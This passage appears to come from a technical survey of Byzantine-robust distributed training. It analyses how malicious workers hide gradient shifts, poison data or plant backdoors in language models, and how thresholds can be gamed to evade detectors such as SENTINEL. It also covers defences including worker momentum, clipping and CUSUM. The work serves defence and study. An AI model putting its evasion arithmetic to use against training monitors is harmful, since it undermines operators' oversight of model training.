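In the earlier gradient example, honest messages had noise of length 10, and attackers hid a shift of length 3 inside it. Suppose 25 of the 100 workers are attackers and repeat the same shift every round. They move the average by 25 × 3/100 = 0.75 per round. The honest noise in the average has a length of about 10/√100 = 1, so the shift is hard to see in any single round.

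Over 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 75. The noise points in a different direction each time and mostly cancels, so its total length is only about √100 × 1 = 10. After 10,000 rounds, the shifts total 7,500 and the noise about 100.

These totals ignore the honest gradients, which push the parameters back toward their best values with a strength that depends on the curvature. The next table shows how far the parameters move with a step size of 0.1, ignoring the noise.

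| Curvature | After 100 rounds | After 5,000 rounds | Eventual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.001 | 7.5 | 295 | 750 |
| 0 | 7.5 | 375 | No limit |

SENTINEL's theorem allows for an attack at every step, so accumulation doesn't contradict it. But the theorem bounds the gradient, not the distance.

### Why a detector needs memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that accumulation is unavoidable for any aggregation rule that looks at each round separately. This includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Even on simple bowl-shaped losses, such rules can be left with an extra loss of order

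δσ² / μ

where δ is the share of malicious workers, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and μ is the curvature. Longer training doesn't remove this error, and it grows without limit as the curvature approaches zero.

The proof describes two situations that a rule without memory cannot distinguish. In a version with simple numbers, the first situation has 100 workers, all honest, and each has a 5% chance per round of drawing rare data. A worker's gradient is x − 4 with rare data and x otherwise. The average gradient is x − 0.2, so the best value of x is 0.2.

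In the second situation, all honest gradients are x and the best value is 0. Fifteen workers are malicious, and about five of them send x − 4 in each round. The exact number varies as it would by chance in the first situation. The server receives the same kind of list in both situations, so it can't tell whether to count the unusual values, as it should in the first, or ignore them, as it should in the second. With a curvature of 0.01 instead of 1, the two best values would be 20 apart.

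The detector can solve this problem by recording which worker sent each value. After 100 rounds in the first situation, each worker has sent the unusual value about five times. In the second, 15 workers have sent it about 33 times each, and the other 85 have never sent it.

Karimireddy and colleagues use this idea in a method called worker momentum. Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of its latest gradient:

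mᵢ ← (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · mᵢ

The honest noise partly cancels in this average, but a constant shift stays the same.

| β | Length of the noise in an honest message | Length of the attackers' shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 3 |

With β = 0.99, the shift is more than four times as long as the honest noise and easy to detect, so the attackers would have to make it much smaller to stay hidden. Each worker's messages have to be averaged separately. Ordinary momentum averages the combined gradient, which is too late because the shift is already mixed in with the honest messages.

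The second part of the method is centred clipping. The server starts from its previous result v and shortens each worker's difference from v to a maximum length r before averaging:

v ← v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, r/‖mᵢ − v‖)

In the first example of plain averaging, the workers sent 1, 2, 2, 3 and −58. If v is 2 and r is 1, the differences from v are −1, 0, 0, 1 and −60, and clipping turns the last into −1. The clipped differences average −0.2, so the result is 1.8 instead of −10.

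Momentum makes clipping more effective, because the server can choose a smaller r without cutting much from honest messages. With β = 0.99 and r = 0.7, the 25 attackers can bias the result by only about 0.2 a round instead of 0.75, but this still adds up to about 20 after 100 rounds. In their proof, Karimireddy and colleagues use a β closer to 1 and a smaller step size for longer runs, so that the bias attackers can add shrinks towards zero.

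This protection makes training slower. Apart from constants, the proven bound on the average squared gradient after T rounds is

√((σ²/T) · (1/n + δ))

With 100 workers and no attackers, 1/n + δ is 0.01. If 10% are attackers, it is 0.11, so reaching the same bound takes 11 times as many rounds. Adding more workers hardly helps if 10% are still attackers, since the sum is still 0.101 with 1,000 workers.

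Karimireddy and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five were malicious in most tests, and 11 in the tests of inner-product manipulation. Without momentum, every robust rule they tried, including centred clipping, lost a lot of accuracy to the small-shift attack. Momentum generally helped all the rules, and clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

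### The limits of memory

The guarantee for centred clipping covers at most 10% malicious workers, a smaller share than in the experiments. Even at 10%, it allows an error of up to 20 times the typical distance between two honest messages. Karimireddy and colleagues say they didn't try to find the best constants, so the true limit may be much better.

The guarantee also assumes that the same workers are malicious throughout. If different workers could be malicious in each round, the lower bound for memoryless rules would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. This is harder in an open run, because an attacker who leaves and returns under a new name has no history.

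In a pipeline, a worker can't send an average of its past activations, because the next stage needs the activations for the current text. But a verifier could keep a running average of each worker's deviations. SENTINEL records only each worker's threshold violations, so it keeps no record of a constant shift below the threshold. Averaging the deviations would expose such a shift, but probably not reversed gradients, because honest gradients for different texts mostly cancel over time, and so do their reverses.

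### Honest differences set a minimum error

Memory works in these examples because all honest workers send the same gradient on average. Heterogeneous data removes that advantage, because a hospital with unusual patients sends gradients that differ from the others in every round, just as a persistent attacker would.

Suppose each worker's data favours some value a, so its loss is ½(x − a)² and its gradient is x − a. Of 100 workers, 80 always send gradients for a = 0 and the other 20 for a = 10. If all are honest, the best value of x for the whole group is 2. If the 20 are attackers, the best value for the honest workers is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, however long it watches, so any method must be wrong by at least 1 in one of them.

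The same argument gives a general formula. Let G² be the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their mean, and let δ be the share of workers who may be malicious. For losses of this shape, the squared error can be as large as

δG² / (4(1 − δ))

whatever method the server uses. In the example, δ is 0.2 and G² is 16 when all the workers are honest, which gives 1. The minimum error disappears if there are no attackers or if all honest workers have the same gradient, but better statistics can't reduce it.

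*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) reports that researchers have proved lower bounds for robust training when G is limited, and have developed methods whose guarantees match them. It also argues that a fixed limit on G is often unrealistic. Suppose two workers fit a straight line through the origin, and their gradients for the slope θ are θ and 4θ. Their difference, 3θ, has no upper limit. The paper therefore lets heterogeneity grow with the length of the overall gradient, and obtains bounds that fit experimental results better.

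Some methods try to make honest messages more alike before combining them. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) puts the messages into random groups and averages each group. This often reduces the differences, but *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that it isn't guaranteed to in the worst case. Random grouping can also increase the attackers' share. If 20 of 100 workers are malicious and the groups are pairs, the attackers may all land in different pairs and corrupt 20 of the 50 averages, or 40%. *Fixing by Mixing* instead averages each message with its nearest neighbours, which gave smaller and steadier errors in its experiments. Neither approach can get below the minimum error, since both start from the same messages.

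Rejecting unusual messages can harm training even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before, using one image per worker in each round. With no attackers, models trained using the median, Krum or a related rule learned only the two most common digits and reached about 75% accuracy, the share of the data those digits make up. Training with centred clipping was unaffected.

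The minimum error matters most in federated learning, where participants' data can differ greatly. An operator who gives participants random pieces of a shared text collection can keep G small, and larger batches reduce the remaining differences.

### A normal loss can hide a changed model

Loss is an average, so a serious problem in a small part of a model's behaviour barely affects the loss. If 1% of the test text is in a particular language and an attack raises the loss on that text by 0.5, the overall loss rises by 0.005. In SENTINEL's repeated runs, the final loss varied by about that much between random seeds.

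A planted behaviour can be far rarer. If the trigger appears in one of every million test passages, and the loss on those passages rises by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001. If the trigger never appears in the test data, the average doesn't change. In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that one malicious participant in a language model's training could plant a hidden behaviour without lowering the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

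A normal final loss is good evidence that an attack didn't make the model worse on average, but it provides little evidence about behaviour that the test data rarely or never triggers. An operator would need separate tests to look for such behaviour. SENTINEL's theorem has the same limitation because it concerns the training loss, whose gradient can be very small even for a model with a backdoor.

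### How many attackers are realistic?

Most of the examples so far give the attackers a large share of the workers. Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that research on federated learning had generally assumed attackers could compromise far more clients than is realistic. They found that with realistic numbers, even simple defences kept the damage from poisoning small.

If only one of the 100 workers in the accumulation example is malicious, the average shifts by 0.03 a round, compared with 0.75 for 25 attackers. After 100 rounds the total shift is 3, well below the noise of 10, and it takes about 1,100 rounds to match the noise. Once the honest gradients balance the bias b, the extra loss is b²/(2L), so reducing the number of attackers from 25 to one makes it 625 times smaller.

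Dolatabadi and colleagues defend their use of 25% to 37.5% malicious workers as standard, and list eight papers that assume between 19% and 47%. They don't expect such high shares in practice, but want a system that works in the worst case and deters attackers. They also say detection approaches 100% when there are fewer malicious workers. However, the experiment they cite varies how many of the attackers act together, not how many there are.

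The share an attacker can realistically control depends on the system. In a federated service with a million phones, an attacker needs 10,000 of them to control 1%. INTELLECT-1 never had more than 14 machines, so a single one was at least 7% of the run. In a pipeline with eight workers per stage, one attacker is 12.5% of a stage, which matters more than the attacker's share of the whole run. Participants who are paid for each machine also have a reason to register many.

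A small share of attackers is also less reassuring when they want to plant a behaviour, since Tang and colleagues needed only one participant to do so. The case for ignoring small groups is therefore strongest when attackers are trying to lower accuracy in a very large federated system. It is much weaker for training runs with a few dozen or a few hundred machines, where one person can plausibly control a substantial part of a stage.

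## Why a low false positive rate is hard to reach

A smaller group of attackers does less damage, but a larger share of the workers a detector flags will be honest. Suppose ten of 1,000 workers are malicious, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% per worker. It flags nine attackers and about ten honest workers, so more than half of the workers it flags are honest. If 100 of the workers were malicious, the same detector would flag 90 attackers and nine honest workers, so only about 9% of the workers it flagged would be honest.

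If a share π of the workers is malicious, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With ten attackers among 1,000 workers, the false positive rate f has to fall to 0.1% before precision reaches 90%. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson used the same reasoning to argue that false alarms limit intrusion detectors more than missed attacks do. In his example, a computer system logs a million events a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other events raises ten false alarms a day, a third of all its alarms.

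A detector's published precision depends on the proportion of attackers in the test. SENTINEL's 83.7% precision against mixed attacks comes from stages where 37.5% of the workers were malicious, so an operator who expects one worker in a hundred to be malicious can't rely on that figure.

### Millions of tests

A detector for training also tests each worker many times. In SENTINEL's main experiment, the verifiers checked 104 workers for 4,000 steps, with two messages per step and four measures per message, which makes 3.3 million tests. To expect fewer than one false flag in the whole run, the false positive rate per test would have to be about three in ten million. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold has to be 5.1 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.7 for a false positive rate of 0.7%.

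With the higher threshold, an attacker can deviate 1.9 times as far without raising an alarm. If the damage grows with the square of the deviation, as in the earlier example of a biased gradient, the attacker can do 3.6 times as much damage.

Honest scores may also include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. Under a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails, the same false positive rate requires a threshold of 10.6 standard deviations. A designer would need millions of honest scores to tell which threshold is right, and the scores change as the model trains.

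### SENTINEL's fence and counter

In SENTINEL, these errors lead to bans. Its verifier flags a score that is at least k interquartile ranges from the median, and Dolatabadi and colleagues call k = 1.5 the conventional choice, citing Tukey. But Tukey's rule measures that distance from the nearest quartile. For normally distributed scores, measuring from the median instead moves the limits from 2.7 to 2.0 standard deviations from the median and raises the share of honest scores flagged from 0.7% to 4.3%.

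As described earlier, five violations lead to a ban and 100 consecutive clean steps cancel one. The activation and gradient checks share a single counter. Suppose an honest worker has a probability p of a false flag in each step, independently of other steps. Starting from any moment, the next change to the counter is a cancellation if the worker gets through 100 steps without a flag, which has a probability of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Additions and cancellations balance when

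(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = ½

which gives p = 0.69%. Above this rate the counter tends to rise. Below it the counter tends to fall, but an unlucky series of flags can still lead to a ban.

| Chance of a false flag per step | Average time until an honest worker's ban |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 million steps |
| 0.3% | 51,000 steps |
| 0.5% | 6,200 steps |
| 0.7% | 2,100 steps |
| 1% | 880 steps |
| 4.3% | 120 steps |

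Dolatabadi and colleagues don't publish these figures, which follow from their rule if each completed run of 100 clean steps cancels one violation. Their pseudocode could also mean that every clean step after the hundredth cancels another violation. Violations and cancellations would then balance at a false positive rate of about 3.3%, still below the 4.3% for a fence measured from the median.

Even a 0.3% false positive rate is high for a large run. If each worker averages 51,000 steps before a wrongful ban, a run with 104 workers has one about every 500 steps. An average can also hide a much higher rate for one worker. If eight workers average 0.1%, but all the false flags fall on one worker with unusual data, that worker's rate is 0.8% and it is banned after about 1,500 steps.

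### Why the clean runs had no bans

Yet SENTINEL banned no workers in its clean runs on the three text collections. One reason is that k = 1.5 is only a starting value. In the main experiment, the gradient checks started at k = 3, and the verifier then adjusted k towards its targets of 0.01% for each activation measure and 0.1% for each gradient measure. It can't measure such small rates because eight workers produce only 800 scores in its window of 100 steps, so a single score outside the limits gives a rate of 0.125%, which is above both targets. The verifier therefore has to widen the limits until no recent score is outside them, although it may narrow them again afterwards.

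These targets don't fully explain the result. If all eight tests in a step reached their targets independently, the combined rate would be about 0.44%. At that rate, an honest worker would last about 10,000 steps on average before being banned, and many of the 104 workers would be banned within 4,000. The 1.2-billion-parameter model's set-up had a 5% target for each gradient measure, which is high enough for an honest worker to use up five violations in about 100 steps. Yet its clean run also had no bans.

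The more likely explanation is that SENTINEL keeps each limit at least a minimum distance from the median. Each score summarises millions of entries, so honest scores may vary very little. If their standard deviation is 3% of the median, the 15% minimum for activations is five standard deviations, and fewer than one in a million honest scores would reach it. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't report how much honest scores varied, but variation this small would explain why even a 5% target produced no bans.

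If so, the fixed margin prevented more false alarms than the adaptive rule did, but it also lets attackers deviate by that much without triggering an alarm. Dolatabadi and colleagues had to choose the margin through preliminary experiments on each set-up, and the activation margins ranged from 15% to 35%.

### Honest workers who look unusual

All these calculations treat honest workers as random draws from one distribution. Dang and colleagues point out that when participants have very different data, honest updates may already look like outliers. They recommend that researchers state how they divided the data and measure how uneven the split was. A common method draws each participant's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α, where a smaller α makes the mixes differ more. A false positive rate measured at one value of α may not hold at a smaller one.

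Devices cause differences too. Dang and colleagues mention sensors that drift in different ways, machines with little memory or power, and participants who drop out. In asynchronous training, where workers don't wait for each other, a slow worker may send an update based on an old version of the model. This update can look like the delayed values an attacker might send on purpose, and it is harder to trace an anomaly to its cause.

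Training also keeps changing after the warm-up. SENTINEL clears the flags when more than half of a stage's workers cross the limits, which works if they all shift together. But if a change pushes only three of eight workers over the limits, those three stay flagged. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that asynchronous workers may shift at different times, and they leave this to future work. Their pseudocode also clears the flags after a stage-wide shift without removing the violations already counted. Run as written, it could ban most of a stage after a shift lasting five steps, though the actual code may differ.

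### Workers who rarely take part

A worker's own history can help separate a lasting difference in its data from a sudden attack, but only if the history is long enough. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, show why this fails when devices take part only occasionally. To detect a bias of length ‖b‖ in noise with standard deviation σ, a test needs at least

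K ≥ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² · σ² / ‖b‖²

observations of the same worker. Here α is the false positive rate, 1 − β is the chance of detecting the bias, and the z values come from the normal distribution. For a bias half as large as σ, a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, the test needs 60 observations. A false positive rate of 0.1% raises this to 84. If a phone takes part in 5% of rounds, the operator has to wait about 1,200 rounds for the first test and about 1,700 for the second.

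Behfar and Mortier's alternative is to train several copies of the model, each on a different random group of devices, so the detector doesn't need a long history of any one device. It compares the copies' parameters and their losses on a shared set of examples, then traces any unusual copy back to the devices that trained it. They report that, in simulations with up to 100 devices on a single workstation, this detected planted backdoors earlier and more reliably than a method that relies on each device's history.

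They support the approach with a theorem about two copies that start out identical. After one round, the expected squared distance between them is proportional to

p(1 − p) · ‖b‖² + p · Sₘ + (1 − p) · Sₕ

where p is now the malicious share, and Sₘ and Sₕ are the average squared lengths of the malicious and honest noise. They conclude that poisoning makes the copies diverge. But this holds only if the attackers don't reduce their own noise to compensate. In the earlier gradient example, 20% of workers hid a shift of length 3 by reducing their noise from length 10 to 9.54. The formula gives 1.4 + 18.2 + 80 = 99.6, compared with 100 when everyone is honest, so the copies end up slightly closer together than normal. The comparison of losses might still expose the attack, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

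### Silent hardware faults

Some odd messages are wrong without anyone intending harm. One cause is silent data corruption, a hardware error that produces an incorrect result without setting off an alarm. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites reports that it disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models every one to two weeks and affected a 54-day run at Meta six times.

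The most detailed recent figures come from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It describes AEGIS, a system that found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training, and slowed training by 0.86%. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, and it agrees well with the reports from Google and Meta. At the same rate, a run on 128 GPUs would have one incident in about 21 months. Hardware faults are therefore a regular problem in the largest clusters and probably a rare one in small volunteer runs, unless consumer hardware is much less reliable.

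Faulty machines are hard to identify in advance. In every incident, the same program run repeatedly on the same GPU produced an error only some of the time. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication that should have returned a huge negative number but occasionally returned a value near zero, a large positive number or infinity. Standard offline tests detect about 70% of faulty GPUs and can take more than eight hours to find one.

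Rare faults create a base-rate problem. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 GPUs has one real incident every eight days, and a detector raises one false alarm per GPU per year. The operator then gets about 220 false alarms for each real incident.

AEGIS avoids false positives by rechecking suspicious results before reporting them. It runs a quick check alongside training, such as testing whether the row sums of a matrix product C = AB equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. Modern training rounds numbers so coarsely that correct results can fail this check, so AEGIS computes the sums more precisely. If a result still fails, AEGIS repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the two results bit by bit. After Lei and colleagues deployed AEGIS, other methods found only one additional fault. This is encouraging, but the count would not include faults that every method missed.

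Watching the loss is a poor way to detect faults. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into small language models and saw some brief rises in the loss that they couldn't distinguish from normal training. They also criticise an earlier method that raises an alarm whenever a gradient exceeds a fixed bound, because harmless noise can also push a gradient past the bound.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that the size of an error's immediate disturbance can be a poor guide to its lasting effect. They flipped random bits in the outputs of different parts of two small language models. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much each word draws on the others, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end of training. Errors in several other parts caused large spikes that faded. Their system therefore calculates the queries and keys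 twice and uses checks that need less computation elsewhere. It kept two models, with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, close to their fault-free results and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

Whether a flagged hardware fault counts as a false positive depends on what the flag is used for. The flag is useful if it leads to removing the faulty machine, which protects the model, but it is a mistake if it leads to taking away the owner's payment as punishment for sabotage. A detector that sees only the machine's message can't tell a fault from sabotage.

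### How attackers use the slack

Operators respond to false alarms by raising thresholds, which lets every attacker send messages that deviate further from the detector's reference without being flagged. Many detectors also update their references with the messages they accept, so attackers can gradually shift the reference to get even larger deviations accepted.

Suppose a detector accepts a number within 2.7 standard deviations (2.7σ) of a running average. Honest workers send numbers that average zero, and three of the eight workers always send the highest number the detector accepts. If the honest messages all pass, the running average m rises until

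(5 · 0 + 3 · (m + 2.7σ)) / 8 = m

which gives m = 1.6σ. The honest majority stops the average there, which supports Dolatabadi and colleagues' argument that a minority of attackers can't control it. But the attackers can now send 4.3σ instead of 2.7σ. The detector also flags about 14% of honest messages instead of 0.7%, because anything more than 1.1σ below zero is now too far from the average. Each rejected message removes some of the honest influence, so the attackers can push the average further. Under SENTINEL's counter, an honest worker with this rate would last about 36 steps.

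Banning honest workers increases the attackers' share of a stage. If three of a stage's eight workers are malicious and the detector bans two honest ones, the attackers make up half of the remaining six.

The limits can move as well as the average. In the earlier example of SENTINEL's fence, the median score was 10, the middle half of the scores ran from 9 to 11, and the upper limit was 13. If three of eight workers send messages that score just under 13, they supply more than a quarter of the scores, which brings the upper quartile close to 13. Once the window fills with the new scores, the upper limit rises to about 16. If the attackers keep scoring just under the limit, it rises to 21 and then 29. The interquartile range offers no protection once attackers supply more than a quarter of the scores, even though SENTINEL is meant to tolerate nearly half. SENTINEL also adjusts k, which might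 slow or stop this growth, but the paper doesn't test this kind of attack.

Measuring spread with the median absolute deviation instead, as TinyGuard does, would reduce the problem. This measure can withstand extreme values from just under half of the workers. With a starting limit of 13 and the same three attackers, the limit would never rise above about 19.

### Adding up evidence over time

Instead of asking whether one message is extreme, a detector can ask whether a worker's messages keep deviating in the same direction. The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For each worker, the detector keeps a total S and updates it after every message:

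S ← max(0, S + z − κ)

Here z is the deviation in standard deviations and κ is an allowance that the detector subtracts for each message. The detector raises an alarm when the total S reaches a limit h. With κ = 0.5 and h = 3, deviations of 1, 2, 0, 1 and 2 give totals of 0.5, 2, 1.5, 2 and 3.5. The fifth message triggers an alarm, although no message was more than two standard deviations from normal. Deviations of 1, −1, 0, 1 and −1 leave the total at zero.

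If honest deviations are independent and normally distributed, CUSUM with κ = 0.5 and h = 5 raises a false alarm about once every 930 messages and detects a constant shift of one standard deviation after about ten messages. A test that checks each message separately needs a threshold of about 3.1 standard deviations to match that false alarm rate, and it takes about 52 messages to detect the same shift.

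Unlike SENTINEL's violation counter, CUSUM would soon detect a worker that stays just inside the limit at every step, as long as the statistic records the direction of the deviation or an increase in its size.

An attacker who knows κ can still send a deviation of exactly κ forever without being flagged. A smaller κ reduces this harm but makes the test more likely to flag honest workers with unusual data. If an honest worker's messages are always 0.6 standard deviations above the average, CUSUM with these settings flags it after about 26 messages, whereas the single-message test takes about 150. Heterogeneity therefore limits this remedy too, because κ has to exceed the lasting differences between honest workers. Like worker momentum, CUSUM depends on a history of each worker.

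### References that attackers can't easily move

TrainSDC, for example, uses a more robust reference. At selected points in the model, it measures how much the typical size of the activations changes, and compares each worker's change with the median change among the other workers. Because the median excludes the worker under test, that worker can't shift the reference towards its own value. The system also estimates the normal spread of these differences by taking the median absolute deviation over a window of recent ones, discarding the largest before each update.

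These choices suit a single faulty machine. Several cooperating attackers could still influence the median, and discarding one value would leave their other values in the window. The system also flags only the worker with the highest score in each step, which limits false positives but can miss a second attacker.

A trusted worker could provide a stronger reference. Dolatabadi and colleagues already advise operators to keep at least one of their own workers in every stage, so that training can continue when volunteers leave. A verifier could calculate its running average from that worker alone. This average would be noisier than one from eight workers, but with β = 0.9 and independent noise, the typical distance between an honest message and the reference would rise by only about 2%. Attackers couldn't move this reference directly, although they could affect it by corrupting the model or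 the activations that the trusted worker receives. The trusted worker would also have to see data typical of the whole run, which is easier to arrange with a shared text collection than with data split among hospitals.

### Milder penalties

An operator can tolerate more false positives when each one does less harm. SENTINEL replaces a suspicious worker's gradient with a stored average for one step, and Dolatabadi and colleagues report that brief replacements have no visible effect on the training curves. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat the latest training step after an alarm. If 4.3% of honest messages triggered a replacement, training would lose a little useful work, but the same rate would be disastrous if five false positives led to a permanent ban.

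If the only penalty is an ignored message, however, an attacker can try again at the next step and learn more about the detection limits each time. Milder penalties therefore work best as a first response. An operator can ignore messages that cross a strict threshold, but require much stronger evidence, such as a high CUSUM total or a confirmed calculation error, before banning a worker or withholding payment. Attacks below the strict threshold still pass, but the operator no longer has to loosen it to protect honest workers from bans.

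### Plotting harm against false alarms

An attacker who knows the detector will avoid it, so recall against fixed attacks is no longer relevant, and precision and recall can't show whether a detector makes a good compromise between false alarms and missed attacks. In 2016, David Urbina and colleagues proposed a better comparison for industrial control systems, such as water treatment plants, where an attacker can falsify sensor readings. For each detector setting, they plot the most harm an undetected attacker can do per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less harm at the same false alarm rate. They found that tests that add up evidence over time generally did better than tests of single readings.

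The CUSUM example gives the same result. The next table compares the average deviation, in standard deviations, that an attacker can maintain over 1,000 messages if honest deviations are independent and normally distributed and κ is 0.5.

| Messages between false alarms | Single-message test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 0.51 |

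Reducing false alarms makes the single-message test much less sensitive to attacks, but with CUSUM it only slightly delays detection. Persistent differences between honest workers would change this result, so an evaluation has to include them.

For training, the harm should be a measure of the finished model, such as the increase in loss or the success rate of a backdoor, and the time should be the number of steps between wrongful bans. SENTINEL's published results provide only one rough point on such a curve. The undetected harm is a loss increase of at least 0.171, from the attack that flipped 1% of gradient signs. The time between wrongful bans is uncertain because the clean runs, which covered 12,000 monitored steps across the three text collections, had none. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true rate of one wrongful ban every 4,000 steps, or 25 in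 a run of 100,000 steps.

To draw the rest of the curve, researchers would have to vary the limits, run much longer clean tests, and search again at each setting for the most harmful undetected attack. Reusing the same attack would make stricter settings look safer than they are, because a real attacker would adapt to them.

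## What endpoint-side checks cannot establish

Better thresholds and a longer memory can reduce undetected harm, but they add no information about how a worker produced its messages. SENTINEL, TinyGuard and FLTracer are endpoint-side checks, in which a sender or receiver examines the messages it holds without recomputing the other party's work. Checks of this kind cannot answer some questions, whatever statistics they use.

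### Which checks count

| Check | Endpoint-side? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A worker tests a model update from another worker | Yes | It examines the update without repeating the training |
| A server scores its clients' updates | Yes | The server is the receiver |
| A client inspects the model that a server sent it | Yes | The client is the receiver and doesn't redo the server's averaging |
| A trusted machine between two pipeline stages measures the messages | Yes, but borderline | It handles every message but repeats no stage's work |
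| A stage runs a copy of the previous stage's layers | No | It repeats the sender's work |
| A third party recomputes a worker's step | No | It repeats the sender's work |

The server in the second row could also belong to a split-learning system, in which the participants hold different facts about the same people. One institution might know borrowers' incomes, and another their repayment records. Each turns its data into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a server that holds the labels trains the rest of the model on them. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for poisoned embeddings without access to the participants' data or models. It keeps the embeddings closest to the median, on the assumption that most of the training data is clean.

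SENTINEL's verifiers, which are trusted machines, are the hardest to classify. They could count as third parties because they neither do a stage's work nor use the result, but they have no more information than the next stage would about how the sender calculated a message. They only receive more messages to compare.

Researchers use different terms for these checks. Dolatabadi and colleagues use "verification" both for SENTINEL's statistics and for duplicating a stage's work. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, call their check "client-side" because of where it runs. If location defines the category, the copied layers that Lu and colleagues proposed would also be an endpoint-side check, because the receiving stage runs them. Classifying checks by whether anyone repeats the work is more useful, because repeating it gives the correct result to compare with the message.

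A sender can also check its own messages. This helps catch hardware faults, but a malicious sender would skip the check or report a false result.

### Two workers, one message

The basic limit follows from two premises:

1. The checker sees a message but not the data or the calculation behind it.
2. An honest worker with other data could have sent the same message.

If both are true, no test of that message alone can separate the malicious worker from the honest one. The test receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must treat them the same way. Even a test that makes random decisions satisfies

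P(flag | a malicious worker sent g) = P(flag | an honest worker sent g)

A test that flags the malicious worker's message 90% of the time would also flag the honest worker's message 90% of the time.

In the earlier two-stage pipeline, the first stage multiplies its input by 3, so for an input of 2 it should send 6, and the second stage then computes a gradient of −6. Suppose the first stage sends 9 instead. The output is then 4.5, above the target of 4, so the second stage computes a gradient of +4.5 and lowers its parameter when it should raise it. The second stage cannot detect the error from this value alone, because an honest first stage would send 9 for an input of 3, and the second stage never receives the input.

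Comparing workers gives a detector more information, but the same argument applies to a whole set of messages. In the earlier example with 100 workers, the server didn't know whether any of them were attackers. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) proves that knowing the number of attackers doesn't solve the problem. In a version with ten workers, the server knows that exactly three are malicious. Eight workers send 0, one sends −7 and one sends 7. If the malicious workers are the one that sent 7 and two that sent 0, the seven honest workers average −1. If they are the one that sent −7 and the same two that sent 0, the honest average is 1. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any single estimate of the honest average is wrong by at least 1 in one of them.

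The proof still works if each worker reports the full distribution of its data instead of a single number, because a malicious worker can imitate an honest worker's distribution exactly. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar pair of cases to prove a lower bound on the error of training.

Malicious workers can do damage even with honest messages. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* describes an attack called mimic, in which every malicious worker copies the same honest one. In a test on handwritten digits, five of 25 workers were malicious and the workers' data differed. Accuracy fell to 37.33% with Krum and 64.27% with the coordinate-wise median, but plain averaging reached 92.73%. When all the workers had similar data, every method stayed above 90%. The robust rules did worse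 because they treated a message with several copies as typical. A detector could easily flag six identical messages, but the messages alone wouldn't reveal which of the six workers was honest.

### Could honest data have produced it?

The premise about other data is easier to attack than the one about what the checker sees. Whether it holds depends on the model and on what data an honest worker might plausibly have.

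It holds exactly for linear regression with unrestricted data. The loss for an example with inputs x and label y is ½(θ · x − y)², and its gradient is

(θ · x − y) · x

Suppose the parameters θ are (1, 2) and a malicious worker sends the gradient (−3, 1). For an example with inputs (−3, 1) and label −2, the model predicts −1, so the error is 1 and the gradient is also (−3, 1). An honest worker with that example would send the same message.

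Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove a broader result for systems with convex (bowl-shaped) losses in which each participant trains a personal model linked to a shared one. If a participant can steer the shared model to a target by sending false gradients that converge over time, it can also get the model as close as it likes to that target by using false data and following every other instruction correctly. The reverse is also true.

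The analysis also identifies messages that no honest participant could send. In one version of the system, an honest participant could send any gradient. In another, which links the personal and shared models differently, no honest gradient can be longer than a fixed limit λ, so the server can safely reject anything longer.

Neural networks aren't convex, so the proof doesn't cover them. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) tests them experimentally by taking harmful gradients from known attacks and searching for images and labels whose real gradients come as close to them as possible. An exact match wasn't guaranteed, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values and a network usually has far more parameters.

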